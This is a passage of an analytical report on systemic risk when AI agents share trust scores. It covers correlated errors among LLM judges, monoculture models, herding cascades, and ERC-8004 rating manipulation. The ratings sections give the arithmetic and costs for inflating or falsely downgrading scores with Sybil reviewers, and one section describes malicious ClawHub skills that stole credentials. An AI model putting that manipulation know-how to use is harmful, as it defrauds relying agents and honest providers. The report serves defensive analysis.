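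On Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for other similarities. On both leaderboards, more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Raters who each pick the best model available may therefore make more correlated errors than raters who choose carelessly.

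The nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the formula k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] for the number of independent votes equivalent to a panel of k members with average pairwise correlation ρ. For these judges, the result is 2.2. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges, however many members it has.

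Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

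For trust signals, the most relevant quantity is how often two checkers both pass the same bad provider. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something close to it. They gave 15 openly available models true and false claims from five datasets and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, the rate of joint acceptance is

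p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Pairing models from different families (different developers' product lines) reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint acceptance of false claims barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, the joint rate was slightly higher across families. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second checker.

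That conclusion depends on how often the checkers err. A joint rate of around 9% at these correlations implies that each model accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, so many of the shared errors would have occurred by chance. Two checkers that each err 5% of the time would err together by chance on only 0.25% of claims. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower their joint rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, a cut of a quarter. Diversity reduces joint errors by a larger proportion when checkers are accurate, provided that it doesn't make them less accurate.

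Agreement between checkers is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that averaging judges' scores does not remove an error they all share, and that neither their scores nor their disagreement can reveal it without an outside reference. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all got 6 of 46 hard science questions wrong.

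All these studies test language models on questions with known answers. None tests raters of AI agents, so ρ for trust signals is unknown. A rater that counts failed payments might share few errors with one that asks a language model for its opinion.

### How a more accurate shared signal can lead to worse choices

In the calculation at the start of this section, a more accurate shared check at least lowered the average loss. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that greater accuracy may not bring this benefit when decision-makers compete for the same options, even when nothing unusual happens.

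Their model has two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

The firm that hires second has the difficult choice between the algorithm and a private evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the next candidate in its ranking, and both miss any excellent candidate it ranked too low. A private evaluator makes different mistakes and might notice that person.

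1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a private evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because a fresh opinion helps whenever it hires second.
2. Make the algorithm more accurate until that firm is indifferent between the two. It now expects the same result from the algorithm as from its own evaluator, given that its rival uses the algorithm.
3. Now let the rival use a private evaluator too. The rival is less accurate than before, so when it hires first it more often leaves a better candidate behind. The firm therefore does better than in step 2, and so does its rival, because their positions are the same.
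4. Make the algorithm very slightly more accurate. Each firm now does strictly better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would still be better off if both used private evaluators.

The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver down. Each firm's choice is rational, and no firm can fix the problem alone.

The proof assumes that a fresh ranking is worth having when two rankings disagree about the best candidate, and that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in others. Under the widely used Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking has no such effect. In one example with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In one case with three candidates, welfare (the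 total value of the people hired) is about 4% lower. In another with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of a possible 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the private evaluators, the firms do best by all using it.

### A limit on the loss

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the loss could get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) bound it in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. They show that when no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice, total welfare is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give.

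The argument compares each firm's hire under the best arrangement with what happens when firms choose for themselves. If an earlier firm has already taken that candidate, that firm benefits from the candidate's work. If the candidate is still available, the firm could do at least as well on average by switching to the source it would use under the best arrangement. It has no reason to switch, so its actual result must be at least as good on average. One of these two groups of candidates accounts for at least half the value of the best arrangement, so the firms' own choices produce at least half that value.

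Welfare can come arbitrarily close to that limit. Suppose one shared source always ranks the best candidate first but orders the rest at random, while another is good at identifying the top two but can't tell which is better. Each firm, hoping to hire first, may prefer the first source. The firms then hire the best candidate but almost always miss the second best, who may be worth nearly as much.

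The bound assumes that a ranking is never more likely to put two candidates in the wrong order than in the right one. If a source can violate this assumption without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the violation is limited, so that the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the factor of 2 becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.6 when δ is 0.2. A provider that buys fake reviews could cause a trust score to violate the assumption.

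The bound also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which fits AI agents poorly because a provider that steals a $100 prepayment is worse than no provider. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that, with negative values, a shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one, and then no ratio of the two describes the loss. The factor of 2 is therefore reassuring when agents choose among honest providers of varying quality, but it is of little use for estimating losses from fraud.

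### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The best-known complaint is that a person whom a shared algorithm ranks low can't get a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, 10 remain unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Those 10 may be different people, but there is no general reason to expect one algorithm to treat any particular group worse than many would.

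They take more seriously the claim that many independent judgements contain more information than one. But they point out that real judgements aren't independent, and that a firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm has missed. They also propose combining the algorithms into one *ensemble* that everyone uses. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms sharing an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms sharing a single ordinary algorithm did worst.

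Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it discourages exploration. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record and the better option has an unlucky start, they may all stop trying it, so its record never recovers. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group is likely to have better luck with it. Over a long enough period, a population with a single shared record is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better.

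### What carries over to agents choosing providers

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the defence against the charge of exclusion depends on limited places. A person can hold only one job, but every film jury can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Software providers are more like the actors, because one translation service can often serve 1,000 agents at once. Threshold rules make the difference larger. Hedden and Raghavan grant that candidates would have a better chance of a job with many algorithms than with one if firms hired everybody above a fixed score. They set that case aside because it implies more jobs, but agents with fixed cut-offs work this way.

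In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms use one ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If the rankings are independent and random, only about 0.3% get none. When each firm picks a language model at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% get none, which is much better than with a single ranking but still far worse than with independent rankings.

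Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox is weaker, however, when providers have ample capacity. Their second firm suffers because the first has already taken the best candidate. If a provider can serve everyone, each agent gets the top choice on its list, and a more accurate shared list gives better results on average. The paradox could still apply to providers that can serve only a few agents, such as a service that employs human translators. For most software services, results are better on average, and the main danger is the small chance that everyone loses at once, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

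Both hiring models describe a one-sided market, in which candidates accept whatever offer they get. This roughly fits providers that sell to any paying customer. The models also give each firm a private evaluator whose mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's, but many agents have nothing comparable. A private check costs too much for a small job, and if an agent asks its own language model instead, the measurements above suggest that the answer will share errors with other agents' answers. The agent's only realistic alternative to the shared signal may be to turn the job down.

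The objection about exploration applies here almost unchanged. As in the model with two options, one agent's choice of a provider doesn't stop another from choosing it. If a provider's only client so far was unlucky or unfair, every agent that reads the record sees the same bad result, and the record can't improve without new work. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little variety can be enough to prevent this, for example if some users have unusual needs or ignore the recommendation. A platform can also send some work to unproven providers, though the agents that take part bear the extra risk.

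An ensemble would be easier to build for agents than for employers, because ERC-8004 already publishes its raw feedback. But pooling helps only when a provider has been checked separately more than once, and most providers haven't been. The pooled score should make fewer mistakes than any of its parts, but it would still be a single signal, so each remaining mistake would reach all 1,000 agents.

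## How a shared score can be manipulated

The errors described so far were accidents, but a provider can also cause one on purpose. In the running example, a dishonest provider can take $100 by fooling one agent directly, or $100,000 by raising its score above a cut-off that all 1,000 agents use. The gain grows with the number of agents that rely on the score, while the cost of moving the score may stay the same.

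Nagaraj and Lee derive a threshold from this in their model of AI agents built on one foundation model, and the same algebra fits a shared score. Let K be the number of agents that depend on the shared target and M the attacker's gain from each. Let C be the cost of attacking the shared target, including the expected punishment. Attacking a single agent instead would gain v and cost c. The attacker prefers the shared target when MK − C > v − c, or

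K > (C − c + v) / M.

If M and v are $100, C is $5,000 and c is $20, an attacker gains more from manipulating the shared score than from fooling a single agent once 51 agents rely on the score. An attacker who could fool every agent separately, at $20 each, would do better to manipulate the score only if more than 250 agents relied on it. Protecting the score better raises C and therefore both thresholds, but a large enough number of agents will exceed any fixed threshold.

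When the common shock was an accident, adding agents left the expected shortfall per agent unchanged. Nagaraj and Lee show that this shortfall rises with the number of agents if an attacker puts in more effort when there is more to gain. The weakest assumption is probably that C stays fixed, because a rater with a million paying customers can afford better defences than one with a hundred. But an open registry has no such income, and anyone can write to it for a small fee.

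### What the ERC-8004 ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet if relying agents are to trust it while some people try to cheat:

- *Comparable values.* The ratings that go into an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- *Robustness.* A minority of hostile ratings can't move the score as far as it likes.
- *Grounding.* Each rating reflects a real, verifiable interaction between the reviewer and the agent.
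- *Economic soundness.* Manipulating the score costs more than it can gain.

They checked every rating on the same three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that the registry met none of the four.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
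| Median cost of moving an agent past a cut-off of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry's values aren't comparable because it accepts almost any number under any tag. Marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollar revenues all share one field. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve the problem. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100. A provider with only perfect marks out of 5 averages 5 and fails a cut-off of 90, even if nobody has attacked its score.

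Scores for the same agent also differ between chains. Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both. At least one of the two scores is therefore a poor measure of an agent's general quality.

Hardly any reviewers attach the optional proof of payment or a record of the task, and the registry doesn't check the proofs. Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers on Base who had sent any stablecoin payment of the kind that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the other reviewers may have been real customers who paid in another way or used a free service. A participant in the forum thread *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests that the blockchain may show only sparse traces of richer activity elsewhere. But a relying agent can't distinguish such a customer's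 rating from an invented one.

Xiong and colleagues compared the price of a rating with the payments that agents receive. Among agents on Base whose payments they could attribute, the median income was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median attack on Base costs $0.0027, about 1/259 of the median agent's income. These income figures are only a rough guide to what a cheat could gain, and they leave out payments made through shared wallets or escrow.

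### Means, medians and breakdown points

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it places almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the mean to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. By this formula, one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Xiong and colleagues give this as arithmetic, not as an attack they observed.

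Restricting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would stop that. An attacker could still add k ratings of 100, which changes the mean to (nm + 100k) / (n + k). Setting this equal to τ and solving for k gives

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up. For the median agent on each chain, k is 1 at a cut-off of 90, mainly because most agents have so few ratings. Five or fewer are enough for 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the chain. These figures cover only the tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100.

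Lowering a score takes even fewer ratings. To pull the mean of n ratings from m to below τ, an attacker needs slightly more than n(m − τ)/τ zeros. If the cut-off is 90, a zero is 90 points below it, while a rating of 100 is only 10 points above it. Moving a score from 95 to just below the cut-off therefore takes about a ninth as many ratings as raising it from 85 to the cut-off.

| Honest ratings | Ratings of 100 that lift a mean of 85 to 90 | Zeros that pull a mean of 95 below 90 | Zeros that pull a median of 95 below 90 |
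|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 56 | 1,000 |

(The table assumes that all the honest ratings are identical.)

The last column shows why statisticians prefer the median when an attacker may control some of the data. The *breakdown point* of a summary is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. For the mean, it is effectively zero if ratings have no limits, because one false record is enough however many honest ones there are. It is one half for the median and one quarter for a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest quarters of the data before averaging.

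A median is harder to manipulate than a mean, but it is less precise. With normally distributed errors and no attacker, it needs about 57% more ratings to match the mean's precision. A median also hides occasional fraud. If a provider robs one client in ten, and that client rates it 0 while the other nine rate it 100, its mean is 90 and its median is 100.

For agents with one or two ratings, the median is as easy to move as the mean. Controlling half the ratings isn't difficult if they are nearly free. At the median fee on Base, 1,000 ratings cost $2.70. The breakdown point protects a score only if something limits how many ratings one person can submit.

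### Finding reviewers who are the same person

A *Sybil identity* is one of many false identities that a single party runs to gain influence. ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent applies only to blockchain addresses, and one person can have any number of those.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing money. A new address usually needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. They recorded who first funded each reviewer, traced the earlier funders, and grouped reviewers who shared a source. They also linked addresses across the three blockchains. They flagged every reviewer in such a group.

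Accounts with the same funder may be unrelated, because a cryptocurrency exchange can pay withdrawals to thousands of customers from one address. The study excluded smart contracts as funders, but that would not exclude an exchange's ordinary wallet. Platforms can create similar patterns. An account associated with Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also gave its users their first coins, honest reviewers among them would appear to be one person. The study calls its groups "candidate" campaigns when it explains its method, which is more cautious than the wording in its abstract.

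In the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour is further evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. A smart contract had funded these wallets, so the main rule would have missed them, and the researchers found the link by tracing the contract's operator. The method can therefore miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones.

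Removing the flagged ratings leaves most of the affected agents with no score. Among those that still had some feedback, flagged ratings had raised the median affected score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. On Ethereum, flagged ratings were most common among agents that offered a working service, which are the agents a client is most likely to hire. Of the rated agents there with a valid file and a service endpoint, 81% had received flagged ratings.

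### Inflated popularity on a skill marketplace

A campaign on ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills that the OpenClaw agent can load, comes closer to showing harm than the registry study, which didn't examine whether anyone lost money. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security company Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February 2026. Within days, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677.

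The attackers gave their malicious skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so that they ranked above the real ones. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. To publish a skill, a person needed only a description file and an account more than a week old. Users had no verified publisher identities to check, so popularity was their main sign of quality. The source doesn't separate victims who trusted the ranking from those who were misled by the names, and it doesn't give a total for the losses.

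Popularity can sometimes be a useful signal. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical security problems among the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, compared with up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. The comparison favours skills.sh because it includes only that site's most popular skills. Even among those 100, up to 9% had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords.

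Marketplaces also publish their own quality scores, which are harder for outsiders to inflate than download counts. But *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which examined skills for software engineering, found that most of these scores are good or average and few are poor. A cut-off based on them therefore rejects very few skills. The scores are also based mainly on a skill's files as written, not on what happens when an agent uses them.

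### False downgrades as an attack

An attacker can also target an honest provider. Suppose a provider has 100 ratings of 95 and all 1,000 relying agents use a cut-off of 90. Six ratings of zero would lower its average to 89.6, and every agent would stop using it. On Base, six ratings cost less than two cents. A competitor could gain customers this way, and an extortionist could demand payment to stop.

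There is no documented case of anyone attacking a rival AI agent with low ratings, so the danger is inferred from how scores are calculated and how threshold rules work. The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain aren't good evidence of such attacks. The largest flagged group there gave the same middling score to 312 agents, which looks more like automated rating than an attack on a rival. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless designed their AgentValve system, which caps payments, to also limit the damage from buyers who pay honest providers and then complain without cause.

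False downgrades may be harder to notice than false praise, because agents that avoid a provider never find out that its score was wrong.

An earlier version of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues gave providers more protection. It limited scores to between 0 and 100. It also required a client to have a signature from the rated agent before posting feedback, which the agent was expected to give when it accepted the task, so strangers could not have posted zeros. The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither rule. The signature would have done little to prevent inflated scores, though, because a dishonest provider would sign for its own false reviewers. De Rossi and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that Sybil attacks remained possible.

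Providers can reply to a rating, for example to show that they gave a refund, and anyone can mark a rating as spam. These responses don't change the built-in average, so they help only if the relying agent or its rater reads them.

### Filtering and proposed repairs

A fair objection to the study is that it tested the raw average, which ERC-8004 never offered as a trust score. The standard leaves others to build the scoring, as well as reputation systems for the reviewers themselves. It also warns that a summary is open to Sybil attacks unless the reviewers are filtered.

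Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that division of labour, but reply that the expected reputation systems for reviewers don't yet exist and that outside scorers still start from the same weak feedback. Some scorers try to filter it. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* includes Sybil resistance as one of four parts of its score. The scoring service trust-agent gives one vote to each group of reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source, so 200 such wallets count the same as one. The service acknowledges that reviewers with separate funding will still look independent. Filtering can change a score substantially. *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet*, a developer's project page, reports that one agent's built-in score fell from 98 to 35 after the developer removed 936 suspected false reviewers.

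Other services pass the feedback summary along. For example, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* specifies how to collect an agent's average rating and number of ratings for use as a signal. Both numbers are easy to inflate if nobody has filtered the reviewers first.

Using several filters with different methods would also reduce systemic risk, since a campaign that deceives one might not deceive the others. But if most agents use the same filtered score, an attacker only has to deceive the filter behind it, and Nagaraj and Lee's threshold applies to that filter too.

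The small sums now at stake also make manipulation less likely, but they offer little reassurance about larger markets. Few people would bother to cheat an agent with 70 cents of income, even if the attack costs a fraction of a cent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that past cyberattacks are a poor guide to systemic ones, because most attackers want easy profit and choose ordinary targets. Someone who wants disruption may attack the shared score even when robbing individuals would pay better.

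Xiong and colleagues propose repairs for each weakness they found, but they haven't built or tested them. Each would bring difficulties of its own.

| Weakness | Proposed repair | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings use different scales | A public list that fixes the unit, range and direction of each tag | Somebody has to maintain the list and admit new tags |
| A few ratings can decide the score | A median or trimmed mean, limits on values and a cap per reviewer | A median can hide occasional fraud |
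| Ratings lack evidence | A link from each rating to a settled payment or confirmed task | A provider can pay itself, and free services have no payments |
| One person controls many reviewers | A cap for each funding group or verified identity | Unrelated customers of one exchange may have to share a vote |
| Ratings cost less than they can gain | A deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses, or more weight for larger payments | Somebody has to judge disputes, and big customers gain power |

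A cap on ratings per reviewer would already matter on Base, where one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. A filter should also ignore suspicious ratings without penalising the agent that received them, because an agent can't control who rates it. On Base, such a penalty would affect 96% of rated agents.

Deposits are harder to design. In the forum discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant argued that a single built-in deposit would not suit the wide range of things agents do. A deposit large enough to protect a $10,000 contract would deter anyone from reviewing a 50-cent job. Xiong and colleagues therefore want the cost of changing a score to rise with the value that the score controls. But the registry can't measure that value directly, because looking up a score leaves no record on the blockchain.

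## Herding on a public signal

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents that rely on the signal drop a provider within the same hour. Several things could explain this, and they look alike to an outside observer.

The agents may have reacted separately to the same news. The provider's score fell from 91 to 89, so each of the 600 agents with a cut-off of 90 could have acted without knowing what the others were doing.

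The agents may also have copied each other, because other agents' choices carry information. An agent that sees 50 others leave can reasonably suspect that they found something wrong, even if its own last job went well.

Or they may have left because each agent does better when it does what the others do. If the provider can't stay open with fewer than 500 customers, an agent with prepaid work there should leave as soon as it expects most of the others to leave, whatever it thinks of the translations.

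*Herding* means acting as others act, or as one expects them to act, instead of on one's own evidence. Copying and matching are herding, but reacting to the same news in the same way isn't. The difference matters because a remedy for one behavior may not work for another. If agents use different cut-offs, fewer of them react at once to a small change in the score, but they can still copy each other. Publishing the evidence behind other agents' choices reduces copying but doesn't protect an agent that fears being the last customer. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews similar effects among investors, along with herding to protect a reputation.

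### How a cascade starts

An *informational cascade* occurs when an agent would make the same choice whatever its private evidence showed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model, in which copying is rational for agents who have no wish to conform.

In the translation example, suppose agents decide one after another whether to hire a new provider, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs a private check that is right 70% of the time. It sees what earlier agents chose but not what their checks found. An agent gains as much from hiring a good provider as it loses from hiring a bad one. It therefore hires if the provider is more likely to be good than bad, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

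1. The first agent has only its own check, and follows it.
2. The second agent can work out the first agent's result from its choice. If its own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents both hired, the third hires too, even if its own check says "bad", because the provider still has a 57% chance of being good. If both refused, it refuses whatever its check says. If they chose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.
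4. Once an agent ignores its own check, its choice reveals nothing new. The next agent faces the same evidence and makes the same choice, as does everyone after it.

Suppose the provider is good. The first two agents both refuse it if the first agent's check is wrong (probability 0.3) and the second agent either gets a wrong result (0.3) or gets a right result and loses the coin toss (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The probability that a wrong cascade has begun after two agents is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The probability that a right one has begun is 0.595, and in the remaining 21% of cases the process starts again. About 25% of sequences end in a wrong cascade (0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595)). Fewer than 1 in 2,000 are still undecided after ten agents.

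If each check is right with probability p, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues derive it, is

(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(p² − p + 1)].

| Accuracy of each private check | Wrong cascade after two agents | Sequences that end in a wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 37% |
| 70% | 19.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% | 14% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 6% |

When each agent's own check is right 70% of the time, an agent that joins the crowd is wrong 25% of the time, against 30% if it relies on its own check, so joining is the better choice for that agent. But the population leaves nearly all its evidence unused. A majority vote of eleven independent checks would be wrong only 8% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 would almost never be wrong.

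Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion. In one example, 100 people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and the initial odds slightly favour A as the better one (51% to 49%). Ninety-nine people have private tips that favour B, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so the second person goes by the initial odds and picks A. Everyone else also picks A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

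The second person loses nothing by joining the first, but everyone behind them misses out on useful information the second person had. Banerjee calls this a *herd externality* and shows that a population can be better off if its first few members can't see one another's choices. A rater could similarly hide a new provider's hire count until a set number of agents have decided.

Agents can make more mistakes when the first to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose the first agent's check is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and all the agents know this. Every later agent then copies the first, so they are all wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent's check were right only 69% of the time, the second would trust its own, and later agents would have more evidence and end up wrong only about 20% of the time. An agent from a company known for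 careful vetting may therefore do more harm by choosing first than an ordinary agent would.

### Scores that count past hires

An agent can join a cascade without watching the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, in the model, an agent can learn as much from the number of hires minus the number of refusals as from the full history. A score that treats past hires, downloads or transactions as evidence of quality gives an agent part of that information.

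Such a score can greatly overstate the evidence. If the first two agents hire a provider and the other 998 copy them, the count reaches 1,000, but at most two private checks support it. If each check is right 70% of the time, the provider has about a 75% chance of being good, the same as after the first two hires. An agent that treats every hire as a separate endorsement will be almost certain that the provider is good. The count also omits refusals, so a provider with 50 hires could have been considered by 60 agents or by 6,000.

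Honest reviews are better evidence than other agents' choices because they describe how the job went. Agents in the 1992 model never learn how earlier choices turned out. If agents left honest reviews, a cascade towards a bad provider would produce bad ones, which could end it. A cascade away from a good provider would last longer, since a provider without jobs gets no reviews.

ERC-8004's ratings are meant to be reviews of this kind, but almost none come with evidence that a job took place. Some raters may use transaction counts instead, since payments at least cost money to fake. That would reduce the problem of invented reviews but increase the problem of cascades.

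### Why cascades break easily

A small amount of new evidence can end a cascade because the cascade itself rests on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public test result can be enough, even if it is less accurate than a single agent's private check. Suppose two agents hire a provider, a million others follow, and then somebody publishes a bad result. The next agent knows that the million later choices added no evidence, so the bad result roughly offsets the second agent's choice. The agent then goes back to using its own check and refuses to hire the provider if that check is also bad.

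Long agreement in a population that decides afresh with every job is therefore no sign of stability. Unlike a cliff effect, a cascade does not need many agents to have cut-offs in the same place. The agents all hold nearly the same weak belief, so they can all abandon it on the same small piece of news. When agents herd because they gain from matching others, each new member instead gives the rest more reason to stay.

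The same fragility makes wrong cascades cheap to correct. In one calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, 1,000 agents choose in turn, and their private checks are right 75% of the time. The population ends in the right cascade 81% of the time. Adding an average of one public result of the same accuracy per 1,000 agents raises this to 86%, and adding ten raises it to 98%. At the $2 a check assumed earlier, ten checks would cost $20, or 2 cents per agent.

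Once a cascade is under way, any public result helps, because by then agents are learning nothing from each other. But a weak public result that appears before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off, because the first agent may follow it, and its choice then reveals less about its own evidence. A rater with only a rough first impression of a new provider may therefore do better to wait before publishing a rating.

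### When it pays to match

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study agents that gain by acting alike. For example, each agent might choose how much of its budget to give a provider. It wants the amount to suit the provider's true quality, θ, and be close to the average amount the others choose. The weight it puts on matching the others is r, which is between 0 and 1.

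Every agent sees the same public signal y, such as a score, and also has a private signal x of its own. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private one. An agent that cared only about quality would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). An agent that also wants to match the others gives it

w = α / [α + β(1 − r)].

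If α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of two thirds instead of one half.

The public signal gets extra weight because it is evidence about both the provider's quality and what the other agents will do. Each agent chooses (1 − r) times its estimate of θ plus r times its estimate of the other agents' average choice. If the others put weight w on y and 1 − w on their private signals, the agent expects that average to be wy plus (1 − w) times its own estimate of θ. Its private signal therefore gets a weight of (1 − rw)β/(α + β) in its own choice. In equilibrium this weight equals 1 − w, and solving for w gives the formula.

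The table shows the agents' errors when both signals have a precision of 1. The last column is the part of the squared error that comes from the public signal and is therefore the same for every agent.

| Weight on matching, r | Weight on the public signal | An agent's average squared error | Part that all agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
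| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

At r = 0.5, each agent is only slightly less accurate than if it ignored the others, but the fraction of its squared error that it shares with them rises from half to four fifths.

Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion is that a more accurate public signal may do harm. Better public information always helps when agents have no useful private information, but its effect is ambiguous when they have some, because it also leads them to rely less on their own evidence.

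The harmful cases turn out to be rare. In a reply with the subtitle "Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con", Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, points out that more precise public information does harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise. The number eight comes from the model itself. A small improvement in the public signal raises the average squared error only when

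α < β(1 − r)(2r − 1),

and the product (1 − r)(2r − 1) is never larger than 1/8, which it reaches at r = 0.75. At r = 0.5 or below, a better public signal never raises the average error.

A client that has given an AI agent eight jobs, and reads a public score based on one stranger's honest rating, would have private information roughly eight times as precise as the score. But all the clients would have to be near that limit, and most look up a score because they have no experience with the agent.

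Svensson's reply concerns average accuracy, so it applies less to systemic risk. With r = 0.5 and β = 1, raising the public signal's precision from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the average squared error from 0.92 to 0.75, so each agent makes better choices. But the part of that error shared by all agents rises from 0.41 to 0.50. Private information in this example is at most five times as precise as public information, well below Svensson's limit.

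For many jobs, r is probably close to zero, since an agent that needs a contract translated gains nothing if others use the same translator. Agents gain from matching when they need a common message format, or when a provider must have many customers to survive. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows for a wider class of models that gains from matching make behaviour more sensitive to public information and raise aggregate volatility. If providers have limited capacity, agents do better by choosing different providers, which makes r negative. When r = −1 and the public and private signals are equally precise, the weight on the public signal falls to one third.

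### Ratings as a way to coordinate

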